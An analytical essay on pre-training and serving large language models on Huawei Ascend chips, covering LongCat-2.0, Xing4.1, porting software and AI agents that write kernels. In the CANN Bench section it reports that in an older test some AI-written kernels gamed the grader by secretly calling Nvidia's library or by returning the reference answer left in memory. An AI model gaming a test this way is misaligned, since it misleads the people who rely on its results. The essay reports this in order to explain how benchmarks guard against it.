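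Some faults corrupt a calculation without stopping it. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a second-hand summary of Meituan's engineering post, lists operations that give identical results every time and a detector for flipped bits in memory. The chips add their results in fixed pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which keeps the run exactly repeatable. No outsider can check Meituan's claim of a clean run, but these are sensible precautions for a company that attempted one.

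### Estimating the chip and the length of the run

Meituan's figures are enough for a rough estimate of the arithmetic:

6 × 48 × 10⁹ active parameters × 35 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If the model had used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, the total would have been 33 times as large. The true figure, including attention, is probably somewhat higher.

Analysts also need the chip's speed to find the duration, so Cunningham uses memory to infer which chip Meituan used. Meituan said memory was the main bottleneck and that its accelerators had less than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Huawei's 910C, with 128 gigabytes, and its Ascend 950 series, with 112 to 144, have too much memory to fit that description. Cunningham therefore settles on the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip from another Chinese maker.

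This reasoning has a weak point, because training software can treat each of the 910C's two 64-gigabyte dies as a separate device. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on dividing models among Ascend chips, describes software that treats 384 chips as 768 participants. An engineer who counts this way would also put a 910C's memory at 64 gigabytes. Meituan's cluster consists of superpods with up to 48 machines each, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses the 910C, has 48 servers. Meituan is therefore at least as likely to have used the 910C as the 910B.

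If Meituan counted dies, the choice hardly matters for the estimate, because one die of a 910C has about the same peak speed as a 910B. The number of days is

operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × MFU × productive share × 86,400)

where the productive share is the part of the time not lost to failures, restarts and similar delays. Cunningham assumes an MFU of 30%, borrowed from Huawei's Pangu run, and a productive share between 40% and 75%. With 50,000 chips at 376 trillion operations per second each, these assumptions give a range of 28 to 52 days. Cunningham's central estimate is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days, which corresponds to a productive share of roughly 63%.

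Cunningham's figure of 33 days is probably close, if a little short, because Meituan's own statements fit a run of five or six weeks. The release gives a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens per day, at which 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days without interruptions. According to Tabbit's summary, the run lasted more than a month. The model card gives "millions of accelerator-days", and if that means at least two million, 50,000 chips needed at least 40 days.

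The assumed MFU of 30% looks less secure. A trillion tokens per day requires about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is 18% of the theoretical speed of 50,000 910Bs. At 30%, the cluster would have processed 1.7 trillion tokens per day, and Meituan would have had little reason to advertise only "more than" one trillion. An MFU of around 20% by this formula, with few interruptions, seems more likely than 30% with many. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 98.48% availability for Meituan's previous large model during a 30-day run on 20 trillion tokens. The same MFU formula gives 15% for Pangu. If Meituan counted whole 910Cs, which have two dies each, the 18% would fall to 9%.

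### How Meituan fitted the model to its chips

LongCat-2.0 has several features that save memory, memory traffic or communication, the most elaborate of which is its attention. With a million tokens of text, ordinary attention has to score about 500 billion pairs of tokens. DeepSeek had already introduced a sparse version, in which a small component called an indexer picks the most relevant earlier tokens and the main attention reads only those. However, the chosen tokens are scattered through memory, and the indexer still has to score every pair.

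Meituan's version selects some of its tokens in unbroken runs, which the chip can read in sequence. This suits the older Ascend chips, which fetch memory in 512-byte pieces and so waste bandwidth on small, scattered reads. When the finished model runs, each pair of neighbouring layers shares one selection, so the indexer runs half as often. The indexer can also score whole blocks of text first, then score single tokens only in the promising blocks. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes tests of the method on two earlier models, the larger of which was the 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash. Meituan lacked the resources to compare the method with anything except full attention on LongCat-Flash.

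The model also replaces some calculation with lookups in a table of 135 billion parameters, which stores information about short sequences of tokens such as common phrases. In a 16-bit format the table takes up 270 gigabytes, more than four 64-gigabyte devices can hold. Meituan therefore had to invent a way to divide the table among chips, on top of the usual methods such as tensor and pipeline parallelism.

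The model also saves work on easy tokens, such as commas. Some of its experts return the token unchanged, so the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion. Every token also passes through an ordinary layer, which the chips can compute while tokens travel to the remaining experts. Meituan presents this arrangement and the sparse attention as ways to cope with limited memory and bandwidth, according to 凤凰网科技's *美团开源万亿参数大模型LongCat-2.0，同步开放国产卡推理代码* (2026).

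The chips probably influenced these choices, but their influence is easy to overstate. LongCat-Flash already used the parallel arrangement of experts, and the phrase table comes from another earlier LongCat model. Most of these savings would also be useful on Nvidia chips, and Meituan supports LongCat-2.0 on GPUs. The model card doesn't compare training speed with and without the new features. The clearest figure, a gain of about 30% in pre-training throughput, comes from connecting up to 48 machines closely in each superpod. This gain comes from the cluster's hardware and layout, so it doesn't show how much the model's redesign helped.

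The resulting model was good but trailed the best of its time. Meituan measured the model's scores itself, and most of the rivals' scores come from their own developers, who may have tested under different conditions.

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
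| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

LongCat-2.0 was close to GPT-5.5 in programming, but Claude Opus 4.8 beat it by almost ten points on software repairs, and all three rivals did better on web searches and science. Cunningham cites outside benchmarks that rank it lower, near lighter models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The chips are not necessarily the cause, because training data, post-training and researchers' experience also affect quality, and Meituan is not among China's leading AI laboratories.

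### China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom, a state-owned company, trained its TeleChat3 models on Ascend in 2025, and Liu and colleagues report extending that work to models with a trillion parameters. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, from late November 2026, is smaller but uses more of Huawei's software. It was trained with MindSpore on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The machines were Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, which join many Ascend chips through fast links, according to Huawei's announcement, carried by 第一财经 in *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

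China Telecom's model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) describes 45 layers in which each token goes to eight of 256 experts and to one shared expert. It also calls the model the largest open model trained entirely on China's domestic stack. LongCat-2.0 is more than five times as large, so this can only be true if a "domestic stack" requires a Chinese framework as well as Chinese chips.

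The team set limits of 300 billion total and 20 billion active parameters before it designed the model, as 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) explains. These limits came more from the model's intended use than from the chip. The team intended it for agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. A small delay in each call adds up over hundreds of steps, so the team wanted a model large enough to plan well but quick to answer.

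Ascend chips have strong Cube cores but relatively weak Vector cores. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adjusted both the model and the training system to this imbalance, and training throughput rose by 15 to 30%, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

Suppose, for example, that Cube work takes up 60% of each training step and Vector work the other 40%, with no overlap. A redesign that halves the Vector work would shorten the step by 20% and raise throughput by 25%. However, the 15 to 30% gain reported by the Global Times combines changes to the model with improvements to the training software, so the redesign accounts for only part of it, and no one has separated out how much.

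Xing4.1 required less arithmetic per token than LongCat-2.0 because it had 17 billion active parameters instead of 48 billion. If China Telecom had also trained on 35 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of LongCat's total. At an MFU of 30%, 8,192 complete 910Cs could do that in a little over three weeks.

China Telecom has been more open about its methods than most. It published the model's parameters and a 32-page report on the architecture, the cluster and the post-training, and in late November it streamed live data from the training system for three days. The stream supports the claim that more than 8,000 Ascend cards were in use, although they may have been used inefficiently. The report is more useful because another laboratory can try to follow the methods it describes. As 云 (2026) notes in *国芯训国模，真交卷了*, many Chinese teams have adapted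 models to domestic chips for inference, but very few have trained a main model on them from the first line of code to the end of pre-training.

On SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of benchmarks, Xing4.1 tied for third place in agent tasks with 96.2 points, 0.4 behind the leaders. It came third in programming with 73.3 points, ten ahead of a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of the named competitors are light Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The top scores in agent tasks are all near 96, so the test can no longer separate good models from the best ones. The results show that Xing4.1 is competitive for its size in China, a standard some way below the world's frontier.

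### ByteDance's Seed-OSS

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has disclosed the least. According to Chi and Xu, its research division confirmed that it had pre-trained the Seed-OSS series of open models on domestic chips. Chi and Xu don't name the chip, give the number of chips or tokens or the MFU, or say which models in the series ByteDance meant. They describe the work as experience for larger runs later, which suggests it was a trial. ByteDance's choice to try domestic chips matters more than the result, because the company has one of China's strongest AI teams and a large stock of Nvidia hardware to fall back on.

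### Efficiency, model quality and the work before the final run

LongCat-2.0 and Xing4.1 leave little doubt that Chinese developers can now pre-train large models on domestic chips. Meituan's scores are self-reported, but both companies have released their models for anyone to test. The disclosed chip counts, throughput and training times are consistent with one another, and faking the runs would have required several companies to coordinate.

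A large training run can succeed on Chinese chips without being as efficient as one on other hardware. In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 19.1% on 384 Ascend 910Cs. The chips spent 31.4% of each step waiting for communication, mostly while tokens travelled to their experts and back. The measurement covers only 21 training steps and lacks a comparison on other hardware, so it is weak evidence of how a tuned run would perform over weeks. But mixture-of-experts models can still lose much of their training time to communication on Huawei's newer superpods.

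DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 on Nvidia H800s provides a rough comparison. It took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 111,000 chip-days, for 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. LongCat-2.0 needed about three times as many operations but at least fifteen times as many chip-days. Most of that difference probably comes from hardware, since the H800 is faster and can train in FP8. It isn't possible to tell from these runs how much comes from software.

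Published accounts also mostly cover final runs that succeeded. Cunningham estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. The rest goes into testing designs, trying out data, training smaller versions and post-training. Researchers change their code constantly during this work, so missing kernels and slow compilers cause more trouble than they do in a long run of one settled design. A company could do its experiments on Nvidia chips and move only the finished recipe to Ascend, and the final run would look just as impressive. Failed attempts rarely become public. The R2 story came from unnamed sources, and other failures like it may have gone unreported.

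None of the models trained in these runs was the best in the world when it was released. By Huawei's own account, Pangu matched a Chinese model released a few months earlier. LongCat-2.0 trailed the best American models, and Xing4.1 competes with other light models. Better chips or software might not have changed that. But the laboratories with the best chance of building a frontier model on domestic hardware have mostly either not tried or not succeeded. Cunningham found that, as of mid-2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, still appeared to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

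## Tools that carry code across, including AI that writes kernels

Chinese laboratories would have less reason to save their Nvidia chips for the most important runs if they could move code to Ascend easily. Engineers are trying to reduce the work this takes at several layers of the stack. A chipmaker can copy CUDA's programming interface so that existing code needs fewer changes. Programmers can write kernels in a language such as Triton or TileLang, which compiles for more than one kind of chip. Projects such as vLLM and FlagOS keep the code that every chip needs in a shared base and put the rest in a separate plug-in for each chip. AI systems can also write the kernels that a chip still lacks.

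### Copying CUDA's interface

AMD's ROCm copies the interface of Nvidia's CUDA, so a tool can convert CUDA code by replacing Nvidia's function names with AMD's. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, becomes `hipMalloc`. AMD's compiler then translates the kernels for its own chips, and engineers fix whatever fails.

Kernels that contain Nvidia machine instructions, as many of the fastest do, still need rewriting by hand. Others run but give wrong answers. For example, a CUDA kernel can add up the numbers in a group of 32 threads in five steps, halving the number of partial sums each time. On an AMD chip with groups of 64, five steps leave two partial sums. If the kernel reads only one, the result leaves out half the numbers.

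Huawei decided against making CANN fully compatible with CUDA, but the Ascend 950 series supports GPU-style threads, which brings CANN closer to CUDA. A kernel that looks up scattered entries in a large table can now work on Ascend in a form close to its CUDA version.

The new interface helps less with attention. According to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), matrix multiplication still runs on separate Cube cores, and each kind of core can load its own code. The programmer therefore still has to divide an attention kernel between the different kinds of core.

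Code that runs fast on one chip may run more slowly on another that accepts the same code. Huawei makes versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory and cache, partly because many chips have manufacturing defects. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR, the cheaper of the two models in the series, with 28 Cube cores and 56 Vector cores. A simple memory test took 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks of work and 391 with 64, apparently because the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. A kernel tuned for 64 cores could therefore take about twice as long as expected on this version.

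### Triton and TileLang

In Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, a programmer describes how to load, process and store one tile of data. The compiler divides the work among threads and places the data on the chip. Each chipmaker supplies the last part of the compiler, which produces instructions for its hardware. On Ascend, that part must also insert the copying steps and assign work to Cube and Vector cores.

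TileLang is similar but lets the programmer control more, such as which fast memory holds a tile and how many tiles to load ahead. That makes a fast kernel easier to write, but the programmer's choices may suit only one chip. Both languages also depend on the chipmaker to add support for each new hardware feature.

AMD's work on DeepSeek-V4 shows how portable languages can provide usable kernels quickly. When the model came out in April 2026, many of its operations had no working AMD kernel and ran through slow, general PyTorch code. Engineers using the inference program SGLang moved the attention operations to TileLang within days and later replaced them with a Triton version. In AMD's own program, ATOM, engineers used Triton to replace an expert kernel that was broken in the company's library, then returned to the library's chip-specific kernel once AMD had fixed it.

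A recipe in Huawei's CANN repository uses TileLang and a compiler that merges operations to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on Ascend. Compiling one short operation cut its time from 30 microseconds to 7.5 for fixed input sizes, and to 10 when the code had to accept inputs of varying size. Both times are compared with uncompiled code, so they don't show how close either version came to an expert's kernel.

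### vLLM, FlagOS and other shared layers

Serving a model to the public takes much more than kernels. The software also has to group requests into batches, keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache) and send each new token to the right user. Most of this work is the same on every chip, and vLLM, an open-source inference program like SGLang, keeps it in shared code. When vLLM starts, it finds the installed plug-in that matches the machine's chip, then calls that plug-in for attention, memory and communication. Huawei's Ascend chips have such a plug-in, so many improvements to the shared code reach Ascend users without a separate port.

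FlagOS, a project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, extends the idea to lower layers of the software stack. It includes a library of operations written in Triton, a compiler with a separate back end for each supported chip, and a common communication library. Its main purpose is to save developers from having to port their code to each Chinese chipmaker's incompatible software.

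Shared software layers work best when new models resemble old ones, and DeepSeek-V4 differs from earlier models. It uses two forms of compressed attention, one with a cache entry for every 4 tokens and the other with an entry for every 128. vLLM's developers had to find memory blocks that suited both and also store data for the component that selects tokens. A plug-in that manages its own memory needs the same change.

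Sharing most of the code does not guarantee similar speed. Shan and colleagues found that in June 2026, vLLM still ran V4 far more slowly on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's. AMD had made much more progress with SGLang. vLLM lagged partly because AMD had put its engineers' time into ATOM, which no customer was using for a live service.

### Day-zero support and the 43 days after V4

A chip has day-zero support for a model if users can run the model on that chip the day the developer publishes the weights. Software teams usually need to know the model's design in advance so they can write new kernels, convert the parameters and test the result. DeepSeek-V4 had day-zero support on two stacks, Nvidia's and Huawei's. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 more than a year earlier, only Nvidia's stack worked from the start.

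Shan and colleagues followed V4's speed for 43 days and recorded results however poor they were.

| Chip | On release | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 with vLLM | About 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt | Nearly 500,000 by June 5 |
| Nvidia B300 with SGLang | Worked without major problems | Three times as fast in less than a week |
| AMD MI355X with SGLang | 1 to 2 tokens per second for each user | More than 100 times the throughput by day 26 |
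| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Working and already optimized | Not measured |

The B200's power use didn't change, so the whole gain came from software. AMD's 100-fold gain mostly reflects how slow its first version was, at one or two tokens per second, which is slower than a person reads. For a user who needed a practical service, AMD lagged by a few weeks. V4-Pro still didn't run across several AMD servers in June.

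Nvidia's own inference program, TensorRT-LLM, did worse than the open-source ones. One of its kernels worked only for models with 4,096 numbers per token, while V4-Pro has 7,168. At first, a check stopped the program with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without rewriting the kernel, so for more than a week the program ran but produced nonsense. Shan and colleagues found the fault and wrote the fix themselves. An established stack makes such mistakes less damaging, because Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang in the meantime.

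Shan and colleagues examined a recording of the smaller V4-Flash running on Huawei's 950DT chips, with 16 participants sharing the work. The software went beyond a basic port by running the shared expert, which every token uses, in parallel with the other experts without adding time. It also planned each attention calculation on small processors inside the accelerator rather than going back to the host computer. Huawei announced the support in a livestream a few hours after the release, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Hardware supply still limited V4's capacity, and DeepSeek warned that this would continue until Huawei shipped machines with the 950PR in quantity, in the second half of the year.

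Day zero is the day a model is published, but the porting began much earlier. DeepSeek reportedly held V4 back by almost three months to make inference run properly on Huawei's stack, according to AI Proem's *Part 2*, a commentary on the release. If so, support for Ascend lagged by up to three months, but users didn't see the lag because the model was released late on every chip. AI Proem adds that most other Chinese laboratories couldn't wait that long.

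Huawei also had a partner that had designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind. If an American laboratory published a new technique, Huawei's engineers would start work on it the same day as everyone else. The few weeks AMD needed may be a better guide to how long that work would take than Huawei's day-zero support for V4, although AMD's chips resemble Nvidia's more closely than Huawei's do.

### DeepSeek's libraries for Ascend

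On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six software projects: TileLang, DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for communication between experts, FlashMLA for attention, the TileKernels collection, and DeepSelect. *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026) reports that the tools build on CANN and do not replace it.

DeepSeek's release of open-source operator tools has separate Ascend repositories for DeepGEMM and DeepEP. This suggests that matrix multiplication and communication, two of the operations that matter most in a large mixture-of-experts model, still differ too much between chips to share one version. That is more modest than the promise the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 made in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, that one set of code could run on every chip.

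Shan and Patel describe the release as part of an exchange between Huawei, which has chips but no leading laboratory to prove them, and DeepSeek, which has leading models but cannot buy enough computing power. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027, and call Huawei's software mature. Epoch AI is much less favorable and puts CANN years behind CUDA. Both assessments may be right, because two strong engineering teams work on the operations DeepSeek needs, while a researcher with an unusual design gets much less support.

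Other laboratories can now start from these libraries, which reduces the work of porting any technique that resembles DeepSeek's. Their availability could also lead Chinese developers to favour designs that already have fast Ascend kernels.

### DeepInfer's speed and revenue

On October 20, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its models, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On December 1, DeepSeek released the production version of the code for Huawei's Ascend chips, which was already serving many users of its V4.1 Flash model.

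*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports DeepSeek's figures for the live service. Requests averaged 98,000 input tokens. Half of users received the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then continued at 138 tokens per second. Each card earned 118 yuan an hour (roughly $17) at off-peak prices. The figures come from two hours on December 1, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026).

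In those 277 milliseconds, the chips processed only about 2,700 new tokens (98,000 × 0.028) for an average request. DeepSeek's servers had stored earlier results for the other 97.2% of the input, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). Such a high share is plausible for AI agents, which resend the same long history with every step. The service is still fast, but its speed depends on the caching system as well as the kernels.

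The revenue figure is equally hard to interpret because it is income, not profit, and DeepSeek did not disclose what it spent on the card, electricity or staff. It also did not publish the same measurements for Nvidia chips under the same load. The numbers show that Ascend can support a busy commercial service, but not that it is as cheap as Nvidia's chips.

Outsiders can't reproduce the whole service yet. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the government-affiliated institute CCID, is quoted in Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) as saying that the missing parts include the distributed cache, the software that separates reading prompts from writing answers, and the system that balances load between copies of the model. Another laboratory would have to build or find these itself.

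Zhong also explains that serving a model is easier to tune than training one because the parameters stay fixed during inference, so engineers can adapt the code closely to one chip. He expects moving services to Ascend to help training indirectly by freeing Nvidia chips for developing the next model. If he is right, good inference software can help a Chinese laboratory catch up even if nobody ports its training code.

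### How AI learns to write for Ascend

An AI agent that writes kernels works in a loop. It reads a description of the operation, writes code, compiles it, runs it on test inputs and compares the results with a trusted program's. It then uses the error messages or the measured speed to write a better version. The work suits AI because a computer can check most attempts within minutes, without human help.

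Language models struggle to write even a first draft of a kernel for Ascend. They have learned CUDA from an enormous amount of public code and discussion, but far less AscendC is public, so they are more likely to invent a function or break a rule when writing it. AscendC also has more rules, since the programmer has to manage buffers, queues and copying. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Claude Sonnet 4 got only 13% of Ascend kernels right when asked to write them directly.

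The AscendCraft system (January 2026) adds a language between the description and the AscendC code. It looks like Triton, which models are better at writing than AscendC, and leaves out many details of the chip. It keeps the decisions that determine speed, such as how to divide work among cores, how large to make tiles and which buffers to use. The system also gives the model examples written by human experts for each type of operation.

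The model then translates its draft into AscendC in up to four passes. It writes the code that launches the kernel, sets up the buffers and queues, and converts the calculation. A last pass handles data whose size in bytes is not a multiple of 32. For example, a row of 1,000 16-bit numbers takes up 2,000 bytes. In the draft the model just loads the row, and in the last pass it replaces the ordinary copying command with one that pads the row to 2,016 bytes. The system compiles the code after every pass, so the model can correct an error before building on it.

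The method worked well on simple operations. Wen and colleagues tested it on 52 kernels from a public benchmark, and 90.4% gave correct results. They did not name the model they used. For speed, they compared the kernels with PyTorch's ordinary mode on Ascend, which calls ready-made kernels one by one:

| Speed compared with PyTorch | Share of the 52 kernels |
|---|---|
| At least 20% as fast | 82.7% |
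| At least 80% as fast | 57.7% |
| At least as fast | 46.2% |

All five optimizer kernels matched or beat PyTorch, but none of the five that reduce many numbers to one (by adding them up, for instance) reached 80% of its speed. Many of the fast kernels were faster because they merged several operations, so they did not necessarily beat Huawei's experts at the same task. The test left out matrix multiplication and convolution because AscendC's tools for the Cube cores work differently from the rest of the language.

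In a separate trial, Wen and colleagues had AscendCraft write two kernels for mHC, a new DeepSeek design for connecting a model's layers. Both were correct at the first attempt and ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as PyTorch's ordinary mode. An experienced Ascend developer then used an AI model to help improve them, raising the speedups to 15.9 and 7.2 times. The automatic versions were a little over 40% as fast as the improved ones. But the developer finished both within a day, so even a mediocre automatic draft can save an expert much of the work.

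### Harder kernels and stricter tests

*CANN Bench*, which Huawei published in July 2026, covers 53 operations at four levels of difficulty. The easiest use only the Vector cores, while the hardest, such as sparse attention, combine Vector and Cube cores in a single kernel. Each operation has 20 public test cases and 80 that Huawei keeps secret, with a wide range of sizes and extreme values. At least half of the public cases use sizes that don't divide evenly into the chip's 512-byte transfers, so a kernel can't pass by handling only sizes that do.

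To judge speed, the benchmark compares a kernel both with Huawei's existing software and with a theoretical limit for the chip:

speed score = (T_base − T_limit) ÷ ((T_new − T_limit) + (T_base − T_limit))

T_base is how long Huawei's version takes, T_new is how long the AI's kernel takes, and T_limit is the shortest time the hardware allows. If Huawei's version takes 100 microseconds, the new kernel takes 70 and the limit is 40, the score is 60 ÷ (30 + 60) = 0.67. A kernel that matches Huawei's version scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. In 63% of the cases, the limit depends on how fast the chip can move data rather than how fast it can do arithmetic, so an agent has to plan the copying of data well to score highly.

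The benchmark also has to guard against cheating. In an older test for Nvidia chips, some AI-written kernels secretly called Nvidia's library. Others calculated nothing and returned the correct answer that the reference program had left in memory. Huawei's evaluation checks that the submitted kernel did the calculation itself. Results from less careful tests may overstate how well AI writes kernels.

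*CANN Bench* contains no scores for particular models but summarizes several other systems. EvoKernel, which stores lessons from its earlier attempts, raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83% on its own version of a standard test. AscendOptimizer made 127 existing kernels 1.19 times as fast on average. AscendKernelGen retrained a model on Ascend code and feedback from real chips. The share of medium-difficulty tasks for which at least one of ten attempts compiled rose from zero to 95.5%, although code that compiles can still give wrong answers.

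In October, *Beyond Experience* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called AscendEvolve on the 53 operations and their public cases. The paper argues that an agent can't learn from experience about a method it has never thought of trying. AscendEvolve therefore searches a library of 236 sources, including Huawei's manuals, existing kernels and the files installed on the test machine. It records which version of CANN each source describes, because an example for the wrong version can look right but fail to compile.

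For each operation, the agent proposes several approaches and develops each through repeated tests. If a change makes the kernel worse, the agent goes back to an earlier version. It then takes the best kernel and tries to add useful parts of the others. All three agents in the comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort. Of the other two, Reflexion improves one solution step by step, and OpenEvolve keeps a population of competing solutions.

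| Level and example | Reflexion, correct | OpenEvolve, correct | AscendEvolve, correct | Estimated speed of AscendEvolve's correct kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: activation functions | 96% | 100% | 96% | 1.7 times PyTorch on Ascend |
| 2: softmax | 99% | 78% | 86% | 1.1 times |
| 3: grouped matrix multiplication | 61% | 66% | 60% | 0.75 times |
| 4: sparse attention | 4% | 1% | 35% | 0.25 times or less |

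The percentages count test cases, and the speeds are estimates from the paper's scoring formula. At the hardest level, AscendEvolve's kernels earned 27.9 of their 36.6 points for running without failure and giving correct answers. They earned the other 8.7 for speed, about half of what the same kernels would have earned by matching the speed of PyTorch with Huawei's plug-in. Half is the least a correct kernel can get, and it gets that if it takes at least four times as long as PyTorch with the plug-in, so practically all the correct kernels at this level must have been that slow.

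That is a serious weakness because new models tend to need this kind of kernel. A laboratory would do better to use Huawei's existing attention kernels than the AI-written ones, or to have a human expert write them if Huawei had no version. But at the two easiest levels, AI already writes kernels that are worth using.

The experiment also supports the idea that scarce knowledge of Ascend is a large part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues ran the agent at level 3 without its library, the share of operations for which it produced code that compiled fell from 100% to 62%, and the share of correct cases fell from 60% to 40%. A model can therefore make up for some of what it missed in training by consulting reference material, and Huawei can help by publishing more code and better documentation.

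GPT-5.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model when the paper appeared, so the results on the hardest tasks probably understate what AI could do by the end of 2026. Chinese engineers are also already using American AI to help them move off American chips. GPT-5.5 is an American model, and most of the paper's team works at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which helped post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend.

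### From one kernel to a stable training run

If AI could write any kernel on demand, much of the software barrier would disappear. Progress has been fast enough to take this possibility seriously. Anthropic's weekend port to AMD suggests that strong models can already get a large inference program running on a new chip. A missing kernel for an ordinary operation may soon delay a lab by days rather than weeks, even on Ascend.

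A training run, however, needs many kernels to work together for weeks, and tests of a single kernel cover only a small part of that. *CANN Bench* accepts a BF16 result if its average relative error is below about 0.8%. That is reasonable for one operation in such a coarse format, but an error that always goes in the same direction can build up through dozens of layers and thousands of training steps.

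Rare faults are even harder to catch. A single step of the Shenzhen post-training run launched about 200,000 kernels on the chips the team examined. If one launch in a million went wrong, perhaps because two cores occasionally wrote to memory in the wrong order, each kernel would almost certainly pass 100 test cases, but the training run would hit the fault about once every five steps.

Checking code is also much slower and more expensive on a cluster. An agent can test a kernel on one chip thousands of times a day, but a fault that appears only when 4,000 chips exchange data may take hours to reproduce, and the chips can't do other work during that time. Some problems are outside the kernels. When China Telecom's chips kept switching to a power-saving mode, Huawei had to change the firmware, which a kernel-writing agent couldn't have done from outside.

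AI agents could also help with this work by comparing intermediate results on two stacks, reading error logs or suggesting a better way to divide the model among chips. None of the studies of AI-written kernels tested these tasks, so any estimate of the time saved is a guess. If AI lets researchers get a new kernel in an afternoon, they will also try more unusual designs, so there may be more techniques to port even as each one takes less work.

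For the next year or two, AI will probably lower the barrier much more for inference than for pre-training. In inference, engineers can check outputs against the original model's and restart a faulty server without losing weeks of work. DeepSeek may soon provide a harder test, since it plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. By then it will have its own Ascend libraries, more help from AI and several years of experience with Huawei's engineers, none of which it had in full when its R2 training failed.

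## Ideas, papers and model weights that need little porting

DeepSeek will need many new kernels to train V5 on Ascend, but it can keep its training data, because a text file is the same on every chip. Most techniques fall between these extremes. The table ranks five kinds of technique from least to most dependent on hardware.

| Kind of technique | Example | Work on the other stack |
|---|---|---|
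| Training data and its selection | Labelled examples that American firms sell to Chinese laboratories | Almost none |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | DeepSeek's GRPO | A little framework code, then checks that the training and inference programs agree |
| Model architecture | DeepSeek's sparse attention | New kernels, and sometimes changes to the design |
| Number format | The FP8 format of DeepSeek-V3 | Conversion and tests, or slower 16-bit training |
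| Kernel | FlashAttention-3 | Nearly all the code |

This order is approximate, because converting a finished model from FP8 to INT8 can take less work than adapting an architecture that reads memory in a pattern the new hardware handles poorly.

### What carries over and what engineers redo

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a method for post-training by reward. The model answers the same question several times, and a program scores each answer. Each answer's advantage is

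Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

where r is the list of scores. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. The older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and arithmetic that the second model would need.

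None of this refers to a chip, and the formula takes a few lines in any framework. The difficulty on a new stack is numerical. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and usually stops rewarding an increase once the ratio passes about 1.2. Suppose the inference program gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the training program, with the same parameters, gives it 0.54. The ratio is then 1.8 before any update, and if the software takes the old probability from the inference program, a token in a correct answer contributes nothing to training. *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, from a Shenzhen team, reports differences this large at the worst positions on Ascend.

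Model architecture is harder to port. Meituan adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which an indexer selects 2,048 tokens for the main attention to read. The formulas and training procedure carried over, including the steps of first teaching the indexer to imitate full attention and then training the whole model with the indexer. But *LongCat Sparse Attention* reports that the main attention used only about 4.5% of the memory bandwidth on Meituan's accelerators.

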